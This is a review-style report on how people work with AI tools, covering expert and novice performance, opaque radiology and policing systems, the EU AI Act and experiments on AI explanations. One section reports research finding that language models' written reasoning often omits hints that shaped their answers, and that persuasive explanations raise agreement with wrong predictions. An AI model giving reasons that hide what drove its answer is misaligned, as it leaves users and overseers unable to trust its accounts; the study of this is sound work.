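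How people worked mattered as well as what they knew. Those who kept more of the decisions understood more (a rank correlation of 0.73) and finished less (−0.59). Three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding after handing most of the work to the agent. People who had trusted AI more beforehand felt more confident about their results, but their results were no better. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved when working with AI than they had said they were.

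Ma and colleagues present these findings as hypotheses to test. The sample was small, participants rated their own expertise, and there was no group without AI, so the study cannot show that the agent caused the errors. In a separate exercise without AI, participants reviewed an analysis whose text misinterpreted a near-zero correlation, and none of them caught the mistake.

### Why novices gain most in some settings and experts in others

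In customer support, the tool already contained what the best staff knew. Novices had the most to gain and needed little skill to benefit, because they could send the replies it suggested. The customer's response soon showed whether a reply had worked. GPT-4 could also do the shoe tasks well, so consultants who accepted its answers got good results.

In Ma's task, by contrast, the agent could produce a complete analysis for anyone, and the hard part was seeing that it was wrong. Only people who knew the subject could do that, and most of them still missed the error. Similarly, in the Claude Code sessions, novices reached a verified success about half as often as people with a working knowledge of their subject. AI helps experts more than novices when a task depends on stating precisely what is needed or catching a subtle error.

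The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion about whether AI closes skill gaps. In Ma's study, employees' finished analyses suggest that AI brings novices up to the experts' level or beyond, but their ability to defend those analyses suggests the opposite. The Procter & Gamble trial also gives less support to the idea that AI closes these gaps than its summary suggests. The researchers emphasise that employees who rarely develop products did well with AI. But when working alone without AI, these employees scored about the same as colleagues who develop products regularly, so there was no gap to close, and AI raised both groups' scores by similar amounts (0.32 and 0.43 standard deviations).

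Ma and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI helps weaker workers catch up when time is short, but that experts gain more when they have time to improve the result. They also cite a trial in which experienced open-source programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. These programmers knew their code well, so AI could save them little, and they may have spent time correcting its suggestions.

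Someone can also be more expert than their colleagues and still be worse than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 review found that people gain most from generative AI when it is stronger than they are. As models improve, they will outperform more experts, and the largest gains may move from novices to whoever still knows how to use or check the output. The phishing trial may be an early example, because the agent was more accurate than both junior and senior analysts. Analysts with less than a year's experience caught slightly more attacks than their seniors, which Bono attributes to their doing this work more often.

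### What depended on the models of 2023

Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose the investment problem because GPT-4 got it wrong in 2023. Models have improved greatly since then, so the 19-point loss cannot be used to predict how consultants would do on the same problem with a current one. The list of tasks on each side of the frontier is out of date for the same reason.

The loss came from people missing the AI's mistakes, and that behaviour is more lasting. Bono planted the agent's false verdicts, so the analysts' failure to catch them does not depend on how good any particular model is. In Ma's study, three years after the consultants' study, a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, made a mistake that most people missed. Anthropic already had stronger models by then, and those may avoid this error. But as models improve, their remaining mistakes are likely to be harder to spot, and people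 who rarely find a mistake have less reason to look for one.

The early trials also gave people a chat assistant that answered one request at a time, and users read each reply before asking for the next. An agent can produce a whole analysis before anyone looks at it. One engineer in Ma's study said that when the AI generated a lot of code at once, she found it hard to understand, let alone correct. Trials of chat assistants may therefore understate both how much work people can finish with AI and how much of that work they will fail to check.

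The least secure finding is that people should choose among ideas while AI generates them. Procter & Gamble's staff used a 2024 model, and the researchers note that the staff may not have asked it to help them choose. By 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 was choosing experiments more efficiently than the best human experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's test. But that test had a clear score for every experiment, while the Procter & Gamble staff were choosing among products that nobody had yet tried to sell.

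## What makes an AI recommendation opaque?

In Ma's study of twenty professionals, every participant could see the code that defined a "likely leaver", but most of those who built a model still missed the mistake in that code. Other users of AI cannot see how a system works, and some could see all of its workings without learning anything from them. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the technology researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished these situations by what prevents a user from understanding the reason for a result.

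An AI recommendation can be opaque because its workings are kept secret. A credit-scoring company hides its formula from competitors, and an email provider hides its spam filter's rules from spammers, who would use them to evade the filter. A recommendation can also be opaque because the user lacks the technical skill to understand the system. The chemical-plant inspector who built a monitoring program with Claude has all the code but cannot read it. The third cause is the scale and complexity of the model itself. Burrell's example is a neural network that reads handwritten digits. Anyone with access can print out its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to each part of an image, but the patterns in them do not match the loops and strokes that a person would look for.

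An auditor with access can overcome secrecy, and a colleague who programs can read the inspector's code. Neither would help much with the digit reader, because even its builders cannot explain its results in terms a person would use. A large commercial language model usually presents all of these obstacles. The company does not publish the weights, most users could not interpret them, and the developers can trace only fragments of how billions of numbers produce an ordinary answer.

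### Knowing why, and knowing whether the tool is any good

People can do without an explanation if they can test the result, as with NotCo's recipes. By the same reasoning, an organisation can use an opaque AI if it knows how often the AI is right. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) describes a hospital that tried to find this out and could not.

Researchers spent 11 months in 2019 in the radiology department of a large American hospital, where 23 managers, nearly all of them practising radiologists, were considering five AI tools that interpret medical images. The managers relied at first on a score called AUC, the area under a curve plotting a tool's correct detections against its false alarms. A score of 1 means the tool separates the ill from the healthy perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. To calculate it, developers compare the tool's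 results with "ground truth" labels, the answers they have decided to treat as correct.

| Tool | Developers' reported score | Source of the labels | After the hospital's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age from a child's hand X-ray | 0.99 | Average of three radiologists' opinions | Explored further |
| Urgent cases among chest X-rays | 0.85 to 0.97, depending on the disease | Opinions of four radiologists | Explored further |
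| Outline of a brain tumour | 0.79 to 0.91, depending on the region | Outlines drawn by experts, approved by a neuroradiologist | Explored further |
| Cancer on mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsies | Future unclear |
| Cancer on breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsies or a one-year follow-up | Future unclear |

All five tools disappointed the managers when they tried them on the hospital's own patients. The brain tumour tool marked healthy tissue as tumour and, as one manager put it, "takes half the scalp with it". The managers also could not defend parts of the outline that their own senior specialist had drawn as the correct answer. They said the same tumour could be outlined in several ways that the profession would accept. The bone age pilot had the same problem, because radiologists disagree with one another about a child's bone age and sometimes with their own earlier readings.

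The tools "performed poorly" partly in the sense that they disagreed with a few radiologists at one hospital, whose answers were no more certain than those of the developers' experts. The study is better evidence that nobody could measure these tools well than that the tools were bad. It also shows that a score can mislead even when the labels are sound. In tests of the mammogram tool, radiologists judged each image without the patient's earlier ones, so that they had the same material as the tool. Radiologists regard skipping the earlier images as malpractice, so the tool's reported lead over them is hard to interpret.

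The three tools the hospital kept exploring were the ones whose labels were based on opinion. The managers compared each tool with what they would do without it. They thought their current method of measuring brain tumours was so bad that a flawed tool might improve on it. They also thought a triage tool that wrongly marked a chest X-ray as urgent would do little harm, since a radiologist would still read every image. For breast cancer they wanted long-term outcomes, but the pilots had to rely on one radiologist's judgement for most cases.

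This problem would remain even if every tool were perfectly transparent. Lebovitz and colleagues point out that software that shows the basis for a result might reveal that a tool ignores something radiologists consider essential, but it cannot make an uncertain label correct.

### Are human experts any less opaque?

A radiologist cannot fully explain her reasons, because much of her skill is tacit. She can also be wrong; according to research that Lebovitz and colleagues cite, errors affect between 10% and 20% of diagnoses. If opacity only meant being unable to fully explain a judgement, experts would be opaque too, and it would be unfair to demand more of machines.

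The usual reply is that colleagues can question each other. Radiologists at the hospital phoned one another about difficult cases and discussed the details until they agreed. This works even though neither can explain everything, because the questions are narrower than "why do you think so?" One radiologist can ask whether the other has looked at last year's scan, and the other can check it and change her mind. The profession also judges its members by how they work. A radiologist sued over a missed diagnosis defends herself by showing that she followed accepted practices, and she can do this without proving that her diagnosis was right.

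Questioning people has limits. An expert may invent a justification afterwards, a junior may agree out of deference, and two people with the same training may share the same mistake. Still, questioning establishes fairly well which evidence somebody considered and which steps they took. The hospital's image tools returned only a label, an outline or a probability, so a radiologist who disagreed could not ask how the tool had reached its result.

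### Reasons that a language model writes on request

Language models changed this, since anyone can ask one to justify its answer and respond to objections. Many now also write out a series of steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call such reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning shows what influenced its answer, mostly by changing something and watching the result. In one common test, they ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint in the prompt that suggests a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. Experiments by Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Chen and colleagues in 2025 found that it frequently does not, according to *Legibility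 is Not Interpretability* (2026). *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that the reasoning models in Chen's tests mentioned the hint in less than 20% of cases. A manager who writes "I'm inclined to close the Leeds site, what do you think?" has put a hint in the prompt, and the reply may list sensible reasons for closing the site without mentioning the manager's preference.

Other tests interfere with the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes tests in which researchers ask for the answer without any reasoning, insert a mistake into the steps, or replace the steps with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the written steps probably did not produce it. Results vary with the model and the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports evidence of unfaithful reasoning, especially in larger models, and a 2026 finding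 that models often keep writing out steps long after settling on an answer. It also reports that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to answer correctly. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* likewise concludes that how much the steps affect the result depends on the task's difficulty. So the written reasons may be least informative on routine questions, which make up much of what office workers ask.

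Models built to reason at length explain their answers more faithfully than others, though the evidence is narrow. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three of them, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, but the comparison used one kind of hint on one exam, and stronger models have since replaced all three. The user may also see only the final answer, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how that answer can diverge from the reasoning before it.

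A model's stated reason can be good even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. If a model cites a clause to support its reading of a contract, a lawyer can judge the reading by checking the clause. How the model reached its answer matters more when the concern is improper influence, such as an applicant's name affecting a hiring recommendation, because the written justification may be flawless and still not show whether the name had an effect.

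A firm can test an AI model's explanation against what the model does. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes one method. If the explanation names a factor as decisive, the researcher changes that factor and checks whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. For example, if a model says it rejected an applicant for lacking a licence, the employer could add the licence and run the application again, then change only the name and run it a third time. A human recruiter would remember the application, so in this respect a model is easier to examine than a person. The method shows whether a stated reason made a difference, but not whether the explanation left out other reasons.

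### When colleagues become harder to read

The argument that people can question each other holds only if the person who sends a document can answer for it. AI also makes this less certain. The designer in Ma's study did not understand his own analysis, and a colleague who received it would have had no way to tell.

Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026), in *The Fabricated Front*, looked for this kind of opacity in 1,250 interviews Anthropic conducted about AI at work, with 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 creative professionals and 125 scientists. Colleagues usually infer much from a message or report beyond its content. The researchers distinguished five such inferences that AI makes unreliable, and used the language model GPT-5.4 to search each transcript for them.

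| What a colleague can no longer tell | Name in the study | Share of interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the words express the sender's own manner and attitude | Voice | 62% |
| Whether the sender can account for the content | Provenance | 45% |
| How much work went into it | Investment | 38% |
| Whether the sender was unsure | Vulnerability | 30% |
| Whether the sender was paying attention | Attention | 9% |

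These shares include interviews in which someone only described a practice that could mislead a colleague. Far fewer people raised the concern themselves. They did so explicitly in 29% of the interviews that touched on voice and 11% of those that touched on vulnerability.

People treated these inferences very differently. They concealed effort, attention or uncertainty, or let it disappear, in 822 cases and avoided doing so in only 50. The split for voice and provenance was 464 to 344. Many interviewees rewrote AI drafts to sound like themselves or checked every citation, but few minded if a report implied hours of work they had not done. Van Nuenen and colleagues link this partly to what others can detect. Readers look for dashes and clients run detection software, but nothing can detect from a finished memo that its author never hesitated. They also point out that workplaces mostly treat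 a finished document as proof that somebody did the work.

Several interviews show how this affects shared knowledge. One worker let AI do all the work on a database design, and colleagues now come to that person for expertise in the subject. Jarrahi and colleagues hoped AI would help organisations record who knows what, but it would record this mistake too. A project lead reported that people pay less attention in meetings, or skip them, because an AI takes notes. The notes sometimes leave out tasks that someone had accepted, and when fewer people attend, fewer can correct the notes. A medical student asks an AI tool questions they are "too nervous to ask in real life", so the senior doctor never learns what the student doesn't know.

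The owner of a small handyman business worked out that a graphic designer was passing instructions to an AI. The owner said nothing to her, began writing requests as if prompting the AI directly, and wondered whether to "skip the middleman". Asking her about it might have shown whether she still contributed any judgement.

Participants described their behaviour to an AI interviewer, and the researchers did not observe any colleague being misled. Anthropic recruited the participants through online work platforms, so they may use AI more than most workers. Human coders agreed with GPT-5.4 on about five judgements in six, but agreement was poor on provenance, where the model found fewer cases than they did. The contrast between hiding effort and protecting authorship is more reliable than the individual percentages, because it also appeared when two people coded a sample of the transcripts by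 hand.

Van Nuenen and colleagues doubt that requiring staff to disclose AI use would help much. A reader who sees the label "written with AI" still can't tell whether the sender read the document, agrees with it or could defend it. They suggest that employers specify what people must do themselves and who is entitled to check.

### What European law requires

The duties that the European Union's AI Act sets for "high-risk" systems relate to several of these kinds of opacity. The high-risk category includes uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

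Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, the provider must make the system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately (Future of Life Institute, *Article 13*). Deployers are the organisations that use the system. This requirement limits secrecy and makes allowance for users without technical skill, but it does not require anyone to explain how a neural network's weights produce a particular result.

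Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. As worded in Holistic AI's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the Act divides responsibility for this tendency unevenly between providers and deployers. Awareness alone may also achieve little, since the analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial knew that the agent made mistakes but often missed them.

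According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on the output of an Annex III system, with some exceptions, can demand from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. An employer could presumably meet this requirement by explaining that software ranked the applicants and a manager chose from the top ten, and by stating which qualifications counted. The article does not mention the model's internal workings, so a deployer can probably comply even if nobody can see them.

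In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 13 and 14 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I, which would include most radiology tools. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

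The postponement does not mention Article 86, which has therefore applied since 2 August 2026 on the timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that determine which systems are high-risk have been postponed. If a rejected applicant asked for an explanation under Article 86 today, the employer could plausibly argue that it is not yet required to give one.

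## How do professionals handle recommendations they cannot see into?

Professionals who receive an unexplained recommendation must accept it, reject it or find a way to check it. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed radiologists doing this in three departments of a large American teaching hospital. All three departments used AI tools that gave results without reasons, but only the chest radiologists regularly let those results change their diagnoses.

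The researchers spent ten months and more than 500 hours at the hospital in 2019. They observed 40 radiologists making over 1,000 diagnoses and conducted 33 interviews. Not every diagnosis involved AI; *Diagnostic Doubt and Artificial Intelligence* (Lebovitz, 2019), a conference paper from earlier in the fieldwork, reports that about a third of some 500 did. Because the hospital trains young doctors, the radiologists often explained their thinking aloud as they worked, so the researchers could follow reasoning that usually stays private.

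| | Chest | Breast | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Are there nodules, small growths that may be cancer? | Are there signs of cancer? | Is the child's skeleton developing normally? |
| Evidence | CT scan in many thin slices, older scans | Mammogram, older mammograms, sometimes ultrasound or MRI | One X-ray of the hand and a textbook of standard images |
| AI's result | A circle around each suspected nodule | A star, triangle or plus sign on each suspected spot | An age in years and months, and "normal" or "abnormal" |
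| Agreement with the doctor's first judgement | In a minority of cases | Seldom | In about a third of cases |
| Usual response to disagreement | Examined the spot closely, often changed the diagnosis | Glanced at the spot and dismissed it | Looked at the same X-ray again, rarely changed the estimate |

All three tools used neural networks and had done well in published tests. The bone-age tool, for example, had matched specialists' verdicts of "normal" or "abnormal" in more than 95% of test cases. Radiologists formed their own judgement before looking at the AI's result, so when the two differed, they were comparing that judgement with a mark or number that came without an explanation.

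### How chest radiologists checked a result

A lung nodule looks like a small white circle on a CT scan, as do hundreds of healthy structures. A chest radiologist first scrolled through the thicker slices for an overview, then through the thin ones. She followed each suspicious spot across slices, because a blood vessel continues while a nodule stops abruptly. She also adjusted the contrast to judge the tissue's density and compared the spot with older scans. She might still worry about nodules hidden behind a rib.

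She then clicked an icon, and the screen jumped to the first spot the AI had circled. Sometimes the AI had missed a nodule she had found. More often it had circled spots she had not marked, and nothing on the screen showed why.

Lebovitz and colleagues use the term "AI interrogation practices" for the steps by which experts relate a machine's claim to their own knowledge. The radiologist zoomed in on the circled spot, scrolled through the tissue around it, and changed the contrast again to examine its size, shape and density. She also checked whether it had changed since earlier scans. Then she overruled the AI, agreed with it, or combined the two views into a new one. One doctor, puzzled by three circles, examined each, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another recognised two circled spots as bits of bone that can resemble nodules.

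In this "interrogation", the doctors questioned the scan rather than the AI. They followed the same steps for spots they had found themselves, and none of these steps revealed why the AI had circled a spot. The circle only showed them where to look again. They could use an opaque result because they could test whether there was a nodule in a particular place against the evidence on the screen.

This method has two gaps. When the AI left a spot unmarked, the doctor could not tell whether it had classified the spot as harmless or failed to detect it. And when the AI's result matched the doctor's, the doctor stopped checking. Radiologists were relieved when the tool also found nothing, and one said this made them "very comfortable" ruling out nodules. But both results came from the same scan, so treating the AI's result as independent confirmation would be correlation neglect.

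The chest radiologists nevertheless valued the tool highly. When its results failed to load one afternoon, a doctor messaged and then phoned the technician, read another patient's scan while she waited, and reluctantly finished the first patient's diagnosis without the results.

### Why breast and bone-age specialists did not

A breast radiologist saw more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. The AI often marked spots that she had already judged harmless, such as old scars or calcium deposits that had not changed for years. She would glance at the mark and move on. After years of using the tool, most of the breast radiologists thought it added a step and little benefit, although some found it useful for spotting tiny deposits in dense tissue.

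The absence of a mark was no more useful to the doctors. One explained that she could not cancel the biopsy of a spot she found suspicious just because the AI had not marked it. In another case, a doctor noticed that the AI had not marked a spot for which her colleague had called a patient back. After seeing new images, she recorded the spot as benign. The AI may have been right, but nobody could be sure without following the patient for years.

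The children's specialists had welcomed their tool because they regarded estimating bone age as simple pattern recognition. They compared the child's hand with a textbook that shows one standard X-ray for each year of age. The AI gave results such as 6 years and 4 months, which they could not relate to a method that works in whole years. They also wondered whether it was relying on the wrist bones, which some of them trusted less. One doctor put a boy's bone age at 8 or 9, while the AI put it close to 10. She checked the X-ray and textbook again, found nothing new, and kept her estimate. Software existed that could show which parts of the hand most influenced the result, but the hospital had not installed it.

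Lebovitz and colleagues call this pattern unengaged "augmentation", in which people either ignore the AI or accept its results without reflection, and argue that it is essentially automation. But nearly all the cases they describe in detail are of doctors ignoring the AI, and those doctors are still working alone, with an extra step added. Automation better describes staff accepting whatever a tool returns, which the researchers fear will happen in hospitals with fewer resources and lower standards than Urbanside.

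The tools did not save time in any department. Radiologists ask a colleague's opinion only when they are in serious doubt, but the AI gave one on every case, so they spent longer even on simple ones.

### Which explanation fits?

Lebovitz and colleagues compared the departments to find out why only one of them interrogated the results. They proposed three possible factors: time pressure, the richness of the images, and whether the tool could reduce the doctor's uncertainty. They left these for later research and did not test them separately.

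Time pressure is most plausible as an explanation in the breast department, where doctors said checking the marks was not worth their time. But the chest radiologists were also overworked, and they made time to check because they expected to learn something.

The type of image better explains what happened in the bone-age department. A CT scan offers many slices and contrast settings, so a doctor who returns to a disputed spot can find evidence she did not see the first time. A second look at a single hand X-ray reveals little more. Breast radiologists were in between. They could zoom in, scroll through three-dimensional views and consult older images, but they rarely did so for the AI's marks.

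Breast radiologists were at least as unsure of their diagnoses as chest radiologists, so uncertainty alone cannot be the reason. The two groups needed different kinds of help. Chest radiologists worried most about missing a nodule or failing to tell one from healthy tissue, and the AI pointed to possible nodules. Breast radiologists found it harder to judge whether a spot they had already found was malignant, and a mark from the AI without an explanation did not help them decide.

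Seniority and general attitude did not account for the differences between the departments, since junior and senior doctors used the tools in similar ways and all three departments were positive about adopting AI. Lebovitz's earlier paper did find that radiologists with different levels of expertise approached some of the tools differently, but it included eight residents, who were still in training, while the 2022 study counted only licensed doctors and senior fellows. Opinions of the individual tools did differ sharply. Breast radiologists disliked theirs after years of use. Unhelpful marks lead to a poor opinion of a tool, which then gives doctors a reason not to examine the next mark.

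The tools may also have differed in quality. In published tests, the chest and breast tools performed about as well as radiologists, but the study did not measure how often each tool was wrong at Urbanside. If most of the marks on mammograms were false alarms, dismissing them quickly was a sensible use of three minutes. The same researchers had found in their study of "ground truth" labels that a published score can reveal little about how a tool performs on a hospital's own patients.

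The three departments differ in all these respects at once, so comparing them cannot isolate a cause. The study does show that skilled professionals can use an opaque tool, and how they do it. It also counts against the view of an AI research leader at Urbanside that users need no explanations if they know a tool performs well. The doctors had tools with good published results and still did not simply accept them.

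The study cannot show that interrogation made the diagnoses better. Few patients' outcomes were known, and a doctor who changes her diagnosis after seeing an AI's result may make it worse. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists moved towards the AI's predictions without becoming more accurate on average. Lebovitz and colleagues also warn that doctors who regularly endorse an AI's results may reproduce its errors.

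Urbanside was also a well-resourced hospital with leading specialists, under strict American regulation. An approved tool could not go on learning, and the vendor needed further approval to release a new version. The tools therefore did not change during the study, and the doctors had time to learn how each one tended to behave. People have less opportunity to do this with a language model that its developer updates every few months.

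### Bankers who trusted tools they did not understand

The radiologists noticed that their tools were opaque because the results contradicted their own judgements, but many staff at an investment bank did not notice that theirs were. For *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide*, Anthony (2021) spent two years observing four groups of bankers who used software to analyse financial data. All of them took steps to confirm that an analysis was trustworthy, but these steps did not always require anyone to understand the software's calculations.

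In some groups, junior bankers assembled the data and ran the software, and only senior bankers interpreted the results. Both juniors and seniors took the algorithms for granted. In other groups, juniors also interpreted the results, and seniors questioned their reasoning and choices. These bankers understood how the algorithms could affect an analysis.

The opacity in the first kind of group came largely from how the bankers divided the work, since colleagues at the same bank understood what their tools were doing. A likely reason is that the juniors who ran the software never had to explain what the results meant, and the seniors who explained the results never saw how the software produced them. Anthony found that this way of working affected the analyses and held back the juniors' expertise, with consequences for their careers.

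Bankers also have no equivalent of the CT scan. Anthony's dissertation, *Three Essays on the Relationship Between Technological Tools and Knowledge Work* (2018), describes how people at the bank had to validate results without a physical mechanism or a theory to check them against. A radiologist can examine the tissue, but a banker who doubts an analysis can only examine its data and assumptions, so it is more important that someone understands the calculation.

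### Police staff who replaced the predictions

*In the land of the blind, the one-eyed man is king* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) is based on 31 months of fieldwork with intelligence officers in the Dutch police. These officers had previously searched databases for their colleagues. The police now wanted them to interpret predictions from the Crime Anticipation System and turn them into advice for local police managers. The system used three years of records to predict where and when crimes such as burglary were most likely, and displayed the riskiest places as coloured squares on a map. Waardenburg's doctoral thesis, *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (2021), describes the officers' work in detail.

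At first the officers copied every prediction into a list. Managers found the lists too long and too vague, so the officers tried to find out why the system coloured a particular square. The data scientists who had built it sent them the list of variables, which included average house prices and the time since the last burglary, but did not say which variables had mattered for a given square.

One police officer explained that his response depended on why the system had coloured a square. If the reason was past burglaries, he would send a patrol. If the reason was that wealthy people lived there, he would advise residents to improve their locks. The radiologists, by contrast, needed to know whether a result was right.

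The officers used the police's own records to work out some of the reasons for the system's predictions. They noticed, for example, that it often predicted burglaries in the morning. People who had been at work all day would report a break-in between 8:00 and 18:00, and the officers concluded that the system counted such cases as happening at 8:00. When they suggested a better method, the data scientists defended theirs as the only scientifically proven one. An officer also pointed out that the system was predicting car burglaries where cars were not allowed, and a data scientist replied that the place was a parking area.

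Part of this opacity was probably avoidable. According to Waardenburg, the system used logistic regression, which multiplies each variable by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. A programmer can therefore list the variables that contributed most to any square's score. One officer said even the top three would help. Such a list needs careful reading, because closely related variables can share the credit in misleading ways, but it would have indicated whether a prediction rested mainly on past crimes or on the neighbourhood's population. The data scientists said the reasons for a prediction were not easy to display, and believed they were probably too complex for people to follow.

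The officers could not check a prediction the way the chest radiologists checked a circle, because the crime had not happened yet, and a patrol sent to the place might prevent it. They could only judge whether it was plausible. They began to delete predictions that made no sense to them, cutting the average list from 28 time slots to 5 and from 56 locations to 2. They also added descriptions of the houses and the names of possible suspects. Eventually they replaced the predictions with their own judgements, based partly on a simpler tool they could understand.

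The managers never really looked at the map themselves, and they almost always followed the officers' recommendations. Burglaries in the district fell by 47% in a year while the officers were editing the predictions. The managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm, even though the officers had heavily rewritten its advice. Waardenburg notes that the fall may have had other causes, such as criminals moving into cybercrime.

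The police had hoped the officers would make the system easier to understand. The officers made its results easier to use, but they added a second source of opacity, because a manager who received a recommendation could no longer tell how much of it came from the data and how much from the officer. An organisation that appoints "knowledge scientists" to supply the know-why, as Jarrahi and colleagues proposed, runs the same risk unless those people can find out what the system did.

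### Developers who wanted to leave the experts out

For *When the Machine Meets the Expert*, van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2021) spent two years observing developers who were building a machine-learning system for recruitment at a large international organisation. The usual promise of such systems is that an algorithm will discover in the data what experts have missed, and van den Broek and colleagues report that the developers accordingly set out to keep the recruitment experts "out the loop". But the system also had to be relevant to the people who would use it, and the developers ended up alternating between excluding the experts' knowledge and including it.

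This resembles the cycle between automation and augmentation that Raisch and Krakowski describe, but here it happened while the system was still being developed. The hiring developers also incorporated experts' knowledge into the system, which did not happen in the police case. There, the Dutch data scientists worked in another building and rarely met the intelligence officers, so the officers' discoveries about the data did not change the model. Van den Broek's thesis, *Artificial Intelligence at Work* (2022), follows a vendor of hiring AI and its main client for three years and reports that the technology standardised work and altered the organisation's values as well as the knowledge it produced.

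### Who notices that a tool is opaque?

People's reactions to opacity seem to depend on whether they have their own opinion before they see the result. Radiologists had to reach a judgement first, so they saw every disagreement and wondered why it arose. The intelligence officers knew the police records well enough to recognise an absurd prediction. The police managers and the bankers who split their work between juniors and seniors had less to compare the results with, and they trusted the tools. This pattern is inferred from four studies of very different work. Noticing a disagreement was also not enough to resolve it, as the breast and bone-age specialists found.

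All the fieldwork took place before language models came into general use at work. The tools studied returned a mark, a number or a coloured square, whereas language models give reasons when asked. Lebovitz and colleagues expected that explanations would make it easier for experts to engage with a result, but would not necessarily make them willing to. Reading an explanation also takes time, and a breast radiologist with less than three minutes per patient would have to take that time from looking at the images.

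## Do explanations help people judge AI advice?

If the breast radiologists at Urbanside had seen the reason for each of the AI's marks, they could have compared it with what they knew and dismissed any mark whose reason was poor. This is the main hope behind explanations, and in *Critical Engagement*, Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025) develop it into a philosophical argument about medicine.

In an example from Lim and colleagues, a doctor has settled on one treatment when an AI recommends another. If she can see that the AI relied partly on the patient's ethnicity, she can look into it, discover a genetic risk she had overlooked, and change her mind for a reason. She might also find that the AI has made a rare mistake, and keep to her plan. If the AI is opaque but known to be more accurate than doctors, she can either keep her plan, which will probably turn out worse, or drop it without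 knowing what was wrong with it. Lim and colleagues argue that dropping it compromises her integrity somewhat and leaves her unable to account fully for the decision. They also expect explanations to protect doctors' skills, since a doctor who can examine the AI's reasons is less likely to accept every result.

They claim only that this is one consideration in favour of transparent AI, and that an opaque system's greater accuracy could outweigh it. The argument also covers only explanations that closely reflect how the AI reached its result. They compare a justification composed afterwards to the speeches of a rhetorician whom a doctor hires to defend all her decisions. Because he can defend the bad ones too, a patient can't learn from his speeches which decisions are good. Language models' explanations can easily have the same problem, since they often leave out what influenced the answer.

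If the argument is right, people who see the AI's reasons should accept more of its good advice and reject more of its bad advice. Experiments have mostly found the first effect but not the second.

### Reasons that persuade

Several studies had reported that explanations made people more accurate, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI alone was more accurate still. In one study, people alone spotted fake reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. In such studies, an explanation could raise accuracy just by persuading people to copy the AI.

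Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. Bonuses for the reviews required more than 90% accuracy, so nobody could earn one by copying the AI. Some participants worked alone, and others saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The rest also saw an explanation, which was highlighting in the text for reviews and a short written argument for test questions.

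On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the words that had most influenced the AI. On all three tasks, people with AI help were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, which is complementarity, but explanations did not significantly increase this advantage. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and, on the beer reviews and the test questions, less accurate when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

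For example, if a review opens with praise and ends in disappointment, an AI that wrongly calls it positive will highlight the praise, and a hurried reader may stop there. Bansal and colleagues coded written comments from about 330 participants on how they had used the explanations. About 9% said the highlights helped them read faster, and only 5% said they had used the explanation to check the AI's reasoning. Participants also saw the AI's answer before forming their own, which made it harder to think independently.

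The explanations for the test questions resembled the arguments of Lim's rhetorician. One of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every possible answer, including the wrong ones, in the same tone and at the same length. The AI's answer came with such an argument whether or not the answer was right, so people could not use the argument's presence to detect an error. Bansal and colleagues also tried showing arguments for the two most likely answers when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often on those cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly.

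On the book reviews, explanations seemed to help even when the AI was wrong. Most of its mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, so participants could see that it was wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) cite consistent findings that people's reliance on AI depended more on whether they could verify a claim than on whether they had an explanation.

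### Language models as explainers

Explanations in fluent prose have not changed the pattern. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and most also saw its explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, but they were no more accurate. Much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. The extremely persuasive style mainly slowed people down.

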